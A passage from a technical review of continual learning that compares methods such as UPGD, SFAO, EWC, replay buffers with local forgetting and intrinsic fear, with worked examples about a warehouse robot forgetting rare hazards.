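Penalties usually need to know when one task ends and the next begins. Utility-based perturbed gradient descent (UPGD), from Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, works on a continuous stream. It updates each weight by

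w_new = w − α·(g + ξ)·(1−U),

where g is the gradient of the loss, ξ is random noise and U is the weight's utility, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Useful weights change slowly. The rest change faster, and the noise helps to keep them trainable.

A weight's raw utility is how much the loss would rise if the weight were zero. Measuring this directly would take an extra run of the network for every weight, so Elsayed and Mahmood approximate it from the gradient and keep a moving average of the estimates.

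Unlike Fisher information, utility can show that a mapping is outdated. Suppose a weight is −1 and the new data are best fit by +1, so the loss ½(w−1)² is 2. Setting the weight to zero would lower the loss to 0.5, so the weight's utility is −1.5 and the gate lets it change. No penalty pulls the weight back toward its old value, so it can move all the way to +1.

UPGD protects important weights only weakly. It divides each weight's utility by the highest in the network and passes the result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function. If the highest utility is positive, the most useful weight still takes 27 percent of a full step, while a weight of zero utility takes 50 percent. This delays interference, as a smaller step size would, but does not prevent it.

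Elsayed and Mahmood trained networks on a million examples, one at a time and without replay. In one test, they shuffled the pixels of digit images every 5,000 steps, which made old features useless. UPGD maintained its accuracy, while the accuracy of a streaming version of EWC steadily declined. Both methods kept improving on the reshuffled characters used in the FADE experiments. Streaming EWC was also among the best methods on a larger set of photographs with reshuffled labels. So the penalty did well when most of what it protected remained valid.

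These tests measured accuracy on the current task and never returned to an old one, so they show whether the network kept useful features but not whether it retained a rarely used response.

The moving average of utility also reintroduces a fixed retention horizon. Elsayed and Mahmood tried horizons from 10 to 10,000 updates, and 10 worked best for reshuffled characters. When a weight's input is inactive, its gradient is zero, so its average utility soon falls toward zero. The noise keeps changing the weight, and the version with weight decay also shrinks it, as FADE does, because the decay does not depend on utility.

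### Comparing new gradients with old ones

*Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (Singh, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) presents selective forgetting-aware optimisation (SFAO), which instead controls the direction of each update. SFAO stores up to 200 past gradients. A small descent step of size α using a new gradient g changes the loss on an old example, whose gradient is g_old, by about −α·(g_old·g), so the old loss rises when the two gradients point in opposing directions.

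For each layer, SFAO compares the new gradient with a random sample of the stored ones. It takes the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, and then does one of three things:

- If the similarity is above an upper threshold, which Singh and colleagues varied between 0.80 and 0.95, it applies the update unchanged.
- If the similarity is between the thresholds, it removes the part of the update that lies along stored gradients.
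- If the similarity is below a lower threshold just under zero, it discards the update.

SFAO therefore keeps old knowledge when new gradients conflict with old ones, which is the opposite of UPGD's rule. In the one-weight example, if the only stored gradient moved the weight towards −1, the new gradient has a similarity of −1 to it. SFAO discards the new gradient, and the weight stays at −1 however much evidence arrives for +1.

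Using the highest similarity also lets SFAO accept some harmful updates. Suppose the stored gradients are (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the new one is (1, 0). The highest similarity is 1, so SFAO accepts the update, even though it raises the loss on the data that produced the second stored gradient. Singh and colleagues argue that accepted updates are safe, but their argument requires the lowest similarity to be non-negative.

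The table averages their reported accuracies over the tasks in each benchmark. Synaptic intelligence is, like EWC, a penalty, and it accumulates each weight's importance throughout training. Orthogonal gradient descent always removes the part of an update that lies along stored gradients. The last three rows use the same large network for every method.

| Benchmark | No protection | EWC | Synaptic intelligence | Orthogonal gradient descent | SFAO |
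|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in five groups | 75.7% | 33.6% | 97.0% | 68.0% | 80.5% |
| Shuffled digits | 80.3% | 75.3% | 94.3% | 80.1% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.6% | 21.1% | 65.7% | 71.5% | 70.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.5% | 18.9% | 25.0% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 17.6% | 22.1% | 18.0% | 20.9% | 26.3% |

SFAO was best only on Tiny ImageNet, and on shuffled digits it did slightly worse than no protection. Its clearest advantage is memory. On the grouped digits, it needed 154 megabytes to store gradients, while orthogonal gradient descent needed 1,442. On CIFAR-100, however, SFAO used slightly more memory than orthogonal gradient descent.

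The table is poor evidence that SFAO is better than a well-tuned EWC, because its EWC results are hard to trust. On the grouped digits, EWC scored about 12 percent on three of the five tasks, although guessing between two digits would give 50 percent. Singh and colleagues also report that EWC and synaptic intelligence were often unstable on small networks.

### Penalties compared with replay

EWC's original result has been replicated. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same title as the original, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting on shuffled and rotated digits, though it slightly impaired new learning. But replay has done better than EWC in most recent comparisons of the two.

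*RECALL* (2026) tested EWC and replay on robot models that turn images and instructions into movements, as the models learned from demonstrations of how to recover from failures. EWC preserved the old tasks but limited what the models learned from the demonstrations, while replay balanced the two better. Lowering the learning rate had much the same effect as EWC, with 91.2 percent success on retained tasks but 34.4 percent on the tasks with new data.

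*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported a similar pattern in reinforcement learning agents. Online EWC did not fully prevent forgetting, and stronger penalties appeared to make new tasks harder to learn. Replay preserved old behaviour as long as the buffer held enough samples from past tasks. *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) combined EWC with replay, and most of the benefit came from replay. The strongest EWC penalty made performance worse.

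Penalties work especially poorly when a model must distinguish classes from different tasks without a task label. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) reports that they fail at this even when a pretrained network supplies good enough features. A likely reason is that the model never trains on old and new classes together, as it would with replay, so it has no examples from which to learn the boundary between them.

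*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) contains an exception to replay's lead. In three settings on CIFAR-100, the original EWC scored between 19.6 and 32.8 percent, while a revised version, EWC-DR, scored between 53.5 and 63.8 percent without storing any examples. The form of the penalty therefore matters a great deal. The better variant of iCaRL, a replay method that stores 20 images per old class, scored between 50.5 and 58.6 percent, but iCaRL dates from 2016 and is not a strong test of current replay methods.

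### Weights that matter only in emergencies

Unlike weight decay, EWC leaves the weights on an input unchanged if new data never activate that input, which helps preserve rare behaviour. Rare behaviour is still at risk when it depends on weights that are also used in everyday situations.

Suppose the robot has a sensor that detected a person in the aisle once in every 10,000 old examples, and the right weight from it to "stop" is 1. If the model is linear and the sensor's input is 1 when triggered and 0 otherwise, the weight has F = 0.0001. The warehouse then puts up hanging signs that trigger the sensor all day, and the new data pull the weight towards 0. With a loss of ½w² on the new data and c = 1, the weight settles at F/(1+F), or about 0.0001. A weight with F = 1 would keep half its value. If engineers estimated importance from examples in which half had a person in the aisle, F would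 be 0.5 and the weight would keep a third of its value.

Deliberate sampling may not be enough in a classifier. For a final layer that chooses between "stop" and "go", the Fisher information of a weight on input h is the average of p(1−p)·h², where p is the probability of stopping. If the network has learned to stop with 99.9 percent confidence, p(1−p) is about 0.001, so the response looks unimportant even in a sample made up entirely of emergencies. Online EWC rescales each task's Fisher values, so treating emergencies as a separate task would help, but their importance would then fade at the same rate as everything else's.

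The penalty also doesn't account for how harmful a mistake would be. Schwarz and colleagues note that it protects behaviour on average over the situations an agent meets, regardless of the rewards. Engineers who want extra protection for a response whose failure would be disastrous have to add that weighting themselves. Similarly, a penalty may barely protect a language model's refusals of dangerous requests if the sample contains no such requests. In both cases engineers need examples of the rare situation, which they can also replay during later training.

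## Deleting only the outdated samples from a replay buffer

A replay buffer limits forgetting by retraining the model on old examples, which corrects answers that updates on new examples have worsened. Like EWC, it protects outdated answers as well as valid ones. But a buffer offers a direct way to forget selectively, because engineers can delete a single sample from it but can't delete a single example from a network's weights.

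### Deletion by age and deletion at random

Most buffers hold a fixed number of samples, B, so once the buffer is full, each new sample must replace a stored one. The simplest rule is first in, first out (FIFO), which always deletes the oldest sample. Each sample is then deleted when the Bth sample after it arrives, so the retention horizon is B.

Reservoir sampling keeps a random selection of the whole history. Once the buffer's B slots are full, it accepts the T-th example with probability B/T and overwrites a random slot. After T examples, each one has the same chance, B/T, of being in the buffer, whatever its age.

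Reservoir sampling works well when old data stay valid, and FIFO when they all become outdated. Suppose a mapping becomes outdated after 1 million examples. A FIFO buffer of 100,000 samples will contain no samples of the old mapping after another 100,000 examples, but it will also have lost everything else from before the change. In a full reservoir of any size, about half the samples will still be from before the change after another 1 million examples, and about a tenth after another 9 million.

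*ARROW* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a buffer of recent data and a long-term buffer, each holding about 262,000 observations, and trains on samples from both. Training therefore always includes recent data, but the long-term buffer still holds outdated samples.

### The local change test

*The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test in which an agent has to forget one thing and remember the rest. LoCA stands for local change adaptation. The test is meant for model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a world model that predicts the next state and reward for each action, and uses it to plan. Neuroscientists use similar tests to find out whether rodents and people plan this way.

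Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test to two phases:

1. The agent trains from starting points all over a world with two goals. Reaching the first earns 4 and reaching the second earns 2, so from most places it should head for the first.
2. The first goal's reward drops to 1, and nothing tells the agent so. From then on, it trains only in a small zone around the first goal, which it cannot leave.

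Throughout both phases, the experimenters regularly pause learning and test the agent from starting points across the world. The agent passes if it comes close to the best possible score in both phases. To do so in the second phase, it has to replace one outdated reward, remember the second goal and how to reach it, and change its behaviour in places it no longer visits. Unlike most continual-learning benchmarks, this one penalises an agent for keeping a stale mapping.

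Wan and colleagues tested two well-known agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2, on a simulated arm that has to move its tip to one of two targets. One version of each agent kept every sample, while the other emptied its buffer at the start of the second phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement. Both versions of both agents failed. DreamerV2's model overestimated the first target's reward when the agent kept every sample. When the agent emptied its buffer, the model learned the new reward correctly, but its predictions for the rest of the world became completely wrong.

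Changing the buffer's size does not help. Suppose, for example, that a FIFO buffer holds 100,000 samples from the first phase, 10,000 from around the first goal and 90,000 from elsewhere, evenly mixed by age. All new samples come from around the first goal. If the model predicts the average reward among its samples of that goal, and a fraction f of them is stale, it predicts 1 + 3f. Ignoring the distance to each goal, the agent switches to the second goal, worth 2, once f falls below a third.

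| New samples | Stale share at first goal | Predicted reward there | Old samples from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.0 | 90,000 |
| 10,000 | 47% | 2.4 | 81,000 |
| 20,000 | 29% | 1.9 | 72,000 |
| 90,000 | 1% | 1.03 | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 0% | 1.0 | 0 |

The agent can do well for a while, after samples with the stale reward are no longer the majority and before the valid samples run out. A larger buffer delays both. Changing the buffer's size cannot remove only the outdated samples, because the valid ones are equally old.

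Wan and colleagues tried many buffer sizes with a neural-network version of Dyna, a simpler agent that updates its behaviour using its world model's predictions. The agent failed the test with all of them. The best setting used a large buffer and drew half of each batch from samples with a reward, but the agent still behaved poorly, and with longer training its model forgot the second goal altogether. A linear version of Dyna passed. Its inputs shared few features, which limited interference.

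### The local-forgetting buffer

In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) proposed deleting the oldest sample near the new one instead of the oldest in the whole buffer. To decide what counts as near, they train a neural network that turns each state into a list of numbers. The distance between two states is the straight-line distance between their lists.

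The network learns from random movement at the start of training, 25,000 to 100,000 steps in the experiments. For a state s, a state s′ one action away and a set of randomly drawn other states s_j, training minimises

‖f(s) − f(s′)‖² + (κ − Σ_j ‖f(s) − f(s_j)‖²)²,

where κ is a positive constant. The first term pulls s and s′ together. The second pushes the other states away until their squared distances from s add up to κ. States that the agent can reach from each other in few steps therefore end up close together, even if the raw inputs are camera images. The network then stays fixed, and the buffer handles each new sample as follows:

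1. It computes the distance from the new sample's starting state to the starting state of every stored sample.
2. It selects the stored samples within a radius D.
3. If there are at least N of them, it deletes the oldest one.
4. It adds the new sample.

A sample's lifetime now depends on how often the agent returns to the same neighbourhood, not on how much data arrives in total. If the warehouse robot keeps visiting one shelf, new samples replace the old ones for that shelf, while samples from the rest of the building stay in the buffer. Directional forgetting in the tracking filter follows the same principle, and neither method checks whether the new data contradict the old.

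PlaNet and DreamerV2 need a modified version of the buffer because they train on sequences of steps, and deleting a step would break a sequence. Their buffer blanks the outdated reward but keeps the record of movement for as long as any sequence needs it. The model can then keep learning how the arm moves from a sample without also learning its outdated reward.

### Results on the test

With local forgetting, Dyna, PlaNet and DreamerV2 all passed. With FIFO buffers, none of them did.

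In Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, Dyna with local forgetting ended with about 30,000 samples in its buffer. The best FIFO buffer held all 4.5 million samples the agent had collected and still failed. A reservoir buffer also failed. The second phase was twice as long as the first, so even at the end a third of the reservoir's samples would have dated from before the change. The learned distance function did as well as one that Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues wrote by hand for this task.

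The other Dyna task used an 8 by 8 grid, where the agent's position and direction give 256 possible states. Local forgetting kept 100 samples per state, 25,600 in all. The zone around the first goal covers four cells, or 16 states, so the change there could replace at most 1,600 samples, about 6 percent of the buffer.

Agents with FIFO buffers of 900,000 and 1.8 million samples scored close to the best possible on the grid for a time, then declined. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues attribute the decline to the deletion of samples from the first phase. Deletion cannot explain the decline with the larger buffer, which had room for every sample in the experiment. Dilution is a more likely cause, since first-phase samples made up only a sixth of that buffer by the end. An agent that never deletes anything can still forget if it draws its training batches at random from a buffer that keeps filling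 with new data.

On the arm task, DreamerV2 with local forgetting correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at the first target. With a large FIFO buffer, it predicted about 2.5, which matches 1 + 3f when half the samples for that target are stale. With a small FIFO buffer, it predicted about 1 at the first target but had forgotten the reward at the second.

The radius and the count both need tuning. On the grid, adaptation succeeded only with a small radius, and storing more samples per state improved the score in the second phase. The best count varied from 1 in Mountain Car to 100 on the grid. The method also has to compare each new sample with every stored one, which takes a lot of computation as the buffer grows.

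### Deleting by region or by class

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) describes an agent that avoids that search. The agent groups states by reward early in training, and in every run it found three groups: the first goal, the second goal and everywhere else. Each group has its own list of samples and its own part of the model for predicting rewards. When a classifier flags a reward as unlike any seen before, the agent clears the list for the nearest group and retrains only that group's part of the model.

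This agent adapted much faster than one with local forgetting and needed about as much memory and time as an ordinary agent. The ranking was similar in harder versions of the test, with noisy rewards and with a zone that became slippery in the second phase. The agent adapts quickly because it assumes that a single unfamiliar reward means the whole group is out of date, which is true in this test.

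*Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to image classifiers, with classes of images in place of regions. When images of a known class arrive again, the method compares a fixed, pretrained network's uncertainty on the new images with its uncertainty on the stored ones. If the two sets of uncertainties differ enough, the method deletes all stored samples of that class and replaces them with new ones.

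Ashrafee and colleagues argue that a reservoir replaces stale samples far too slowly, and replacement is even slower than they estimate. Their formula has n new images of one of K classes replacing about n/K old images of that class, which assumes that every new image enters the buffer. A reservoir with B slots accepts only a fraction B/T of new images, where T is the number of images seen so far. With 5,000 slots, 10 classes and 40,000 images seen, 500 new images of one class would replace about 6 of its 500 stored images, not the 50 their formula gives.

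The table shows average accuracy for plain replay on CIFAR-10, with five tasks and one drift in the appearance of earlier classes. Full relearning means retraining on a complete set of new labelled images of the drifted classes.

| Buffer size | No drift | Drift, ordinary reservoir | Drift, targeted deletion | Drift, full relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 34.4% | 32.4% | 51.9% | 56.0% |
| 5,000 | 66.2% | 47.6% | 73.9% | 75.3% |

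Drift lowered accuracy by only 2 points with the smaller buffer but by 19 with the larger one, because it held more outdated images. The larger buffer was still more accurate. Targeted deletion did better with drift than the ordinary reservoir did without it, so part of its gain probably comes from revisiting old classes late in training, not from removing outdated samples. Targeted deletion also needs a large enough buffer. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it lowered one replay method's accuracy from 10.7 to 7.3 percent when the buffer held 500 samples.

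### Changes that reverse

When a change affects the whole environment at once, a sample's age may be a good enough guide to whether it is outdated. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, trained DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, to control a simulated walking robot, then doubled gravity or halved the strength of the robot's motors. Cutting the buffer from about 150,000 samples to the latest 10,000 at the moment of the change raised the later average score from 256 to 459 under double gravity, and from 173 to 467 with weak motors. A detector based on sudden jumps in the model's prediction error flagged the gravity change within 1,000 frames, with no false alarms beforehand. But when gravity rose by only half, the agent that kept its full buffer recovered to about 900, while the one that cut its buffer reached about 716, because much of the old data still applied.

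In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) compared a full buffer with a window of the latest 10,000 samples under several kinds of change. They also tried a buffer that keeps a more varied mix of old experience. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Change in motor strength | Full buffer | Latest 10,000 | Varied mix |
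|---|---|---|---|
| Halved permanently | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| Switches between half and full | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| None | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Deleting old samples helps when a loss of strength is permanent but hurts when the same loss comes and goes. In separate runs, emptying the buffer once, at the first change, gave the best score of any method after a permanent loss (425, against 220 for the full buffer). When full strength kept returning, this method scored much lower than the full buffer (312 against 487).

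Yang and colleagues motivate this with a formula for estimating a single number. Suppose a share ρ of N samples is stale and off by M, the noise has standard deviation σ, and a window of w samples contains no stale ones. The window gives the smaller error when

ρ²M² > σ²(1/w − 1/N).

According to the formula, with N = 150,000, w = 10,000 and ρ = 0.9, the window does better than the full buffer once M exceeds about 1 percent of σ. In the experiments, however, the window did worse even after a permanent 40 percent loss of motor strength. A world model has to learn much more than one number, so discarding samples probably hurts it far more than the formula implies.

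Local forgetting doesn't protect against reversals either. If the warehouse goes back to its holiday layout, the buffer will have deleted the holiday samples for the shelves the robot visited most in the meantime.

### How much memory an agent needs

Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, question whether an agent should try to remember old tasks at all. They propose judging the agent by its average reward over an unlimited future, with a limit on computation per step. By this standard, losing information that will never be useful again does not lower the agent's average reward.

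They illustrate this with shuffled images of handwritten digits. Each task shuffles both the pixels and the labels, so that knowing one task helps little with another. Every other task is the first one again, and the tasks in between never return. At each step the agent receives 16 new images, draws 16 from its buffer and makes one gradient update. Kumar and colleagues compared three agents:

- One had a reservoir of 1 million samples.
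- One had a reservoir of 1,000 samples.
- One had room for 1 million samples but emptied its buffer and restarted its network from random weights after every task.

With 2,000 steps per task, the agent with 1,000 samples quickly forgot the tasks that never returned, while the agent with 1 million remembered them. Even so, their average accuracy was similar.

The reservoir rule helps explain why so little memory was enough. It gives each task space in proportion to how common the task is. Half of all the data came from the recurring task, so about 500 of the 1,000 slots would hold samples of it. After 50 other tasks, each of the other tasks would have about 10 slots. This works well here because the common task is also the one that returns. A situation that makes up one in 10,000 samples would get a tenth of a slot on average, so the buffer would usually hold no sample of it.

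Resetting everything after each task clearly hurt accuracy when tasks lasted 2,000 steps but hurt it only slightly when they lasted 20,000, because the agent then spent only a small part of its time on the recurring task relearning it. To tighten the computing limits, Kumar and colleagues kept the tasks at 20,000 steps and shrank the network's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 100, 25 and 10. As the network got smaller, the agent that reset itself overtook the one that didn't. With 10 units per layer, the agent without resets grew less accurate over time, a case of loss of plasticity.

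These results support forgetting a mapping when relearning it takes little time compared with how long the agent will need it. Emergencies don't meet this condition, because a person who steps into a dark aisle is gone within seconds. The proposed objective could account for this if the reward for hitting someone were negative enough, but the experiments measured accuracy, which counts every mistake equally.

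### Harmless samples near a hazard

The local-forgetting buffer depends on a distance function that it learns early and never revises. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues note that random movement may not reach all the relevant states in a harder world, so the network would have to estimate distances for states it had not trained on. They also note that distances can change. If someone builds a wall across an aisle in the warehouse, two spots that used to be one step apart may become a long drive apart, but the buffer would still delete samples from one side when new ones arrive from the other. Their experiments changed only rewards. Alver and colleagues added a slippery zone, but this is a mild test of changed movement because it alters how reliably an action works, not which places are neighbours.

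A more serious risk is that the buffer will forget rare hazards. These experiments did not test this, but it follows from the deletion rule. Training pulls together states that are one action apart, such as an empty aisle and the same aisle with a person in it. The buffer is therefore likely to treat the two as neighbours, and N harmless trips through the aisle (just one in Mountain Car, where N = 1) can delete the only record of the person.

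Local forgetting could delete the record sooner than the ordinary rules would. Suppose the robot collects 10,000 samples a day, 50 of them in the dark aisle, and N is 100. Local forgetting would then delete the record after two days. A FIFO buffer of 1 million samples would keep it for 100 days, and a reservoir of that size would still have a 27 percent chance of holding it after the robot's first year.

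The distance also ignores the action. Once the robot has learned to stop for people, its new samples from such encounters all show it stopping safely. These can push out the one sample that provides the evidence for stopping by showing what happens if the robot drives on.

Grouping samples by reward, as Alver and colleagues do, carries the opposite risk. Their agent treats an unfamiliar reward as a sign that a region has changed, so a single accident could cause it to delete all its valid samples of ordinary driving in that region.

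Adding the reward to the distance function would stop safe trips from replacing a collision, because they would no longer be neighbours. But it would also keep the stale samples, because the old reward of 4 and the new reward of 1 at the first goal would not be neighbours either. In both cases, the buffer holds an old sample and a newer one from nearly the same state with a different outcome. To tell a changed reward from a rare danger, the agent needs further information, such as an input that shows whether a person is present or a label from an engineer. Engineers can also store dangerous experiences separately, where everyday samples cannot replace them.

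## Dangers that are forgotten because they are rarely met

A separate store for dangerous experiences is useful because ordinary training keeps patterns that recur, whether or not they matter. In *Learning Under Forgetting*, Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026) calculate how often a pattern must recur to survive steady decay.

### The frequency a pattern needs

Gao and colleagues give each pattern a strength w, which would reach a target θ if the model learned the pattern fully. The pattern appears at each step with probability p. When it does, learning closes a fraction η of the gap between w and θ. Decay then removes a fraction λ of the result:

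w_new = (1−λ)·[w + η·x·(θ−w)],

where x is 1 if the pattern appears and 0 if it does not. The average of x is p, so the average strength w* stops changing when

w* = (1−λ)·[w* + ηp·(θ−w*)].

Solving for w* gives the share of full strength that the model keeps in the long run:

w*/θ = (1−λ)ηp / (λ + (1−λ)ηp).

The table shows this share for η = 0.1.

| Pattern appears once in | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.0001 |
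|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 91% | 99% |
| 100 steps | 50% | 91% |
| 1,000 steps | 9% | 50% |
| 10,000 steps | 1% | 9% |

A pattern keeps half its strength when its frequency p is about λ/η, which is 1/η appearances per retention horizon, or ten here. Keeping 90 percent takes nine times as many appearances. When p is far below λ/η, strength falls in proportion to frequency.

Even these averages overstate how strongly a rare pattern is usually retained. One encounter restores at most a tenth of the target strength, and if λ = 0.001, most of that is gone 1,000 steps later. If the pattern appears at random once in 10,000 steps on average, its average strength is 1 percent but the median is only about 0.01 percent, because nearly all of the average comes from the short recoveries after each encounter. Even if a single encounter restored the full strength, the average would be just 9 percent.

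Common patterns can also help maintain the response to a rare one. For a linear model whose patterns share inputs, Gao and colleagues derive the same formula for each direction in the input space, replacing p with the average squared size of the input along that direction. If the robot uses some of the same features to stop for people and for fallen boxes, encounters with boxes help maintain its response to people. But only the rare encounters help maintain its response to whatever distinguishes a person in the dark from an empty aisle.

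Gao and colleagues tested the idea on a small neural network learning labels for 512 identifiers, some far more common than others. They showed a chosen group of identifiers more often and varied the decay. At λ = 0.012 without the extra examples, the network still labelled 1 percent of the group's rarer members correctly with at least 50 percent confidence. Sampling the group about 3.4 times as often raised that share to 82 percent. With no decay, the extra examples barely changed the network's average confidence in the group, because it already knew the labels. At λ = 0.021, the extra examples were too few to help much. Replaying rare examples therefore helps most when they are close to the survival threshold.

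In another experiment, every run used the same examples the same number of times, and only the timing of the extra repetitions differed. The table shows the average probability the network gave the correct label at λ = 0.012.

| Extra repetitions | Chosen group | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Spread evenly | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Late in training | 0.72 | 0.14 |

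With late repetition, 99.5 percent of the chosen group met the 50 percent standard, and none of the rest did. A team that rehearsed emergencies with a model just before a safety test could similarly get an excellent result while damaging the model's ordinary skills and leaving its emergency response to fade in later training.

The formula predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. It implies that doubling λ doubles the frequency a pattern needs to survive, but in the network the required frequency rose about eightfold. Gao and colleagues also stress that their rule does not depend on whether a pattern is true or useful. Common superficial patterns can survive, while rare but meaningful facts may decay unless they are replayed or otherwise reinforced.

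### A grammar rule that loses to a common word

A model can also lose a rare pattern because a common one competes to determine the same answer. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained language models with 11.5 million weights on web text and tested whether they preferred "she" to "he" after "Sue cried because". In one run, the model chose correctly on 94 percent of unseen test items by step 925 but on almost none by step 3,500, although the mix of training data had not changed and still contained evidence for the pattern. The model still completed "Tom cried because" correctly.

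The model's general preference for "he", the more common pronoun in the web text, had become stronger than the rule about names, although the model retained the sentence pattern. Li and Sreedhar tracked the log probability of "she" minus that of "he" after girls' names. In both runs where this measure was reliable, it crossed zero within 100 steps of the collapse in behaviour. The change did not show in the overall training loss.

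The rule survived in none of the runs on web text but in all nine runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories in which "she" often follows a girl's name. Because the two collections differ in many other ways, Li and Sreedhar also tested a different rule, the use of "an" before a vowel, by changing a share of the correct examples in TinyStories to "a". Final accuracy fell from 96 percent with no edits to 67 percent with half the examples changed, 13 percent with nine-tenths changed and zero with all of them changed.

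Li and Sreedhar tried to reverse the loss by inserting text linking girls' names to "she" into the web data, at up to three times the density found in TinyStories, but the rule did not recover in any run. Adding the text before the point of collapse also failed, although one of three models kept the rule while the additions lasted and lost it afterwards. The inserted names differed from the test names, so the models may have learned something about the inserted names without recovering the general rule. This part of the study covers one rule in very small models, but it suggests that protecting a rule before it disappears may be easier than restoring it.

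Larger models appear less prone to this forgetting. In Pythia, a public family of language models with saved copies from throughout training, the smallest models lost the pronoun rule most completely, while those with at least 410 million weights kept it. Today's leading models are far larger, so this rule is probably secure in them, but whether they lose much rarer rules in the same way is an open question. Li and Sreedhar also could not predict this size threshold. Their theory, based on the ratio of supporting to competing evidence, got both of its ranking predictions wrong.

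This also happens outside web data. Li and Sreedhar, in *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, trained a model of the same size on simple stories and ran eight tests of sentence structure. Performance on three of them peaked early and then collapsed in every run.

### How an agent forgets what it avoids

Unlike a language model, a reinforcement learning agent largely determines its own training data. Once it learns to avoid a danger, it stops collecting examples of that danger, which pushes p towards zero.

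Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied this in deep Q-networks (DQNs). A DQN is a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After it receives reward r and reaches state s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

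y = r + γ·max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′ and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that sets how much later rewards count. The agent forgets a catastrophe as follows:

1. It runs into the catastrophe several times and learns low values for the actions that lead there.
2. It avoids those actions, so its new data no longer contain the catastrophe.
3. The old examples leave the replay buffer. If the buffer keeps everything, they shrink to a negligible share of the training data.
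4. Updates for ordinary states interfere with what it learned about the danger, and no examples correct the damage.
5. A dangerous action eventually looks best again, and the agent takes it.

Lipton and colleagues argue that a large negative reward does not break this cycle, because the examples that carry the reward still disappear.

The toy game Adventure Seeker illustrates the problem. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player left or right by 0.01, plus some noise. The reward at each step equals the position, but the player dies by going past either end. A simple policy of moving right below some threshold and left above it works well. A DQN soon found a safe policy, but after further training it always moved right. Moving right does earn more almost everywhere on the hill, and learning to do so displaced the rare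 exception at the edge, much as "he" displaced "she".

The same thing happened in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The agent can fail by letting the pole fall to either side or by running the cart off either end of the track. The DQN settled into a constant rate of failure instead of learning to avoid all four for good.

### A separately trained sense of danger

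Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second neural network F that estimates the probability that a state will soon lead to a catastrophe. It has its own training data:

1. When a catastrophe occurs, the agent puts the last k states before it into a danger buffer. The number k is the fear radius.
2. It puts earlier states from that episode into a safe buffer.
3. At every step, it trains F on a batch drawn half from the danger buffer, with label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with label 0.
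4. It trains the DQN as usual, but subtracts c·F(s′) from the target, where c is the strength of the penalty. If s′ is itself a catastrophe that ends the episode, the target is r − c.

Catastrophes are rare enough that the agent can keep every danger state. Half of F's training examples show danger, even if the agent has not come near danger for a million steps. In Gao and colleagues' formula, this amounts to fixing p at one half, which preserves 98 percent of a pattern's strength when η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001.

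That figure applies to danger as a whole. If the warehouse robot's danger buffer held 10,000 states from collisions with shelves and 20 from near collisions with people, only about one training example in 1,000 would show a person. At that frequency the formula gives 9 percent. Engineers would therefore also have to balance the kinds of danger within the buffer.

A penalty on danger could make the agent so cautious that it does its job badly. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward is lost this way, for rewards between 0 and 1. If the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, and F is accurate, then the policy that is best under the penalty earns an average reward within c·ε of the true optimum. When ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 with c = 0.5, but could be as much as 0.4 with c = 40, the value in Adventure Seeker. The guarantee is therefore useful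 when good work rarely requires going near danger, which is not the case for a robot that shares its aisles with people all day.

They also prove that the loss caused by errors in F shrinks as F gets more training data. But the bound on F's error contains a factor of 3,200, so even a very simple classifier could need tens of thousands of examples for the bound to be useful. The proof also assumes that the examples represent the states the agent visits, whereas in practice half of them come from the danger buffer.

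### Results in toy tasks and Atari games

In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 steps, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 episodes. In Cart-Pole, with a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps, but others kept failing because F detected danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to recover. Lipton and colleagues therefore used a radius of 20. F then gave many states intermediate values, which provided an earlier warning, and the agents did far better than plain DQNs.

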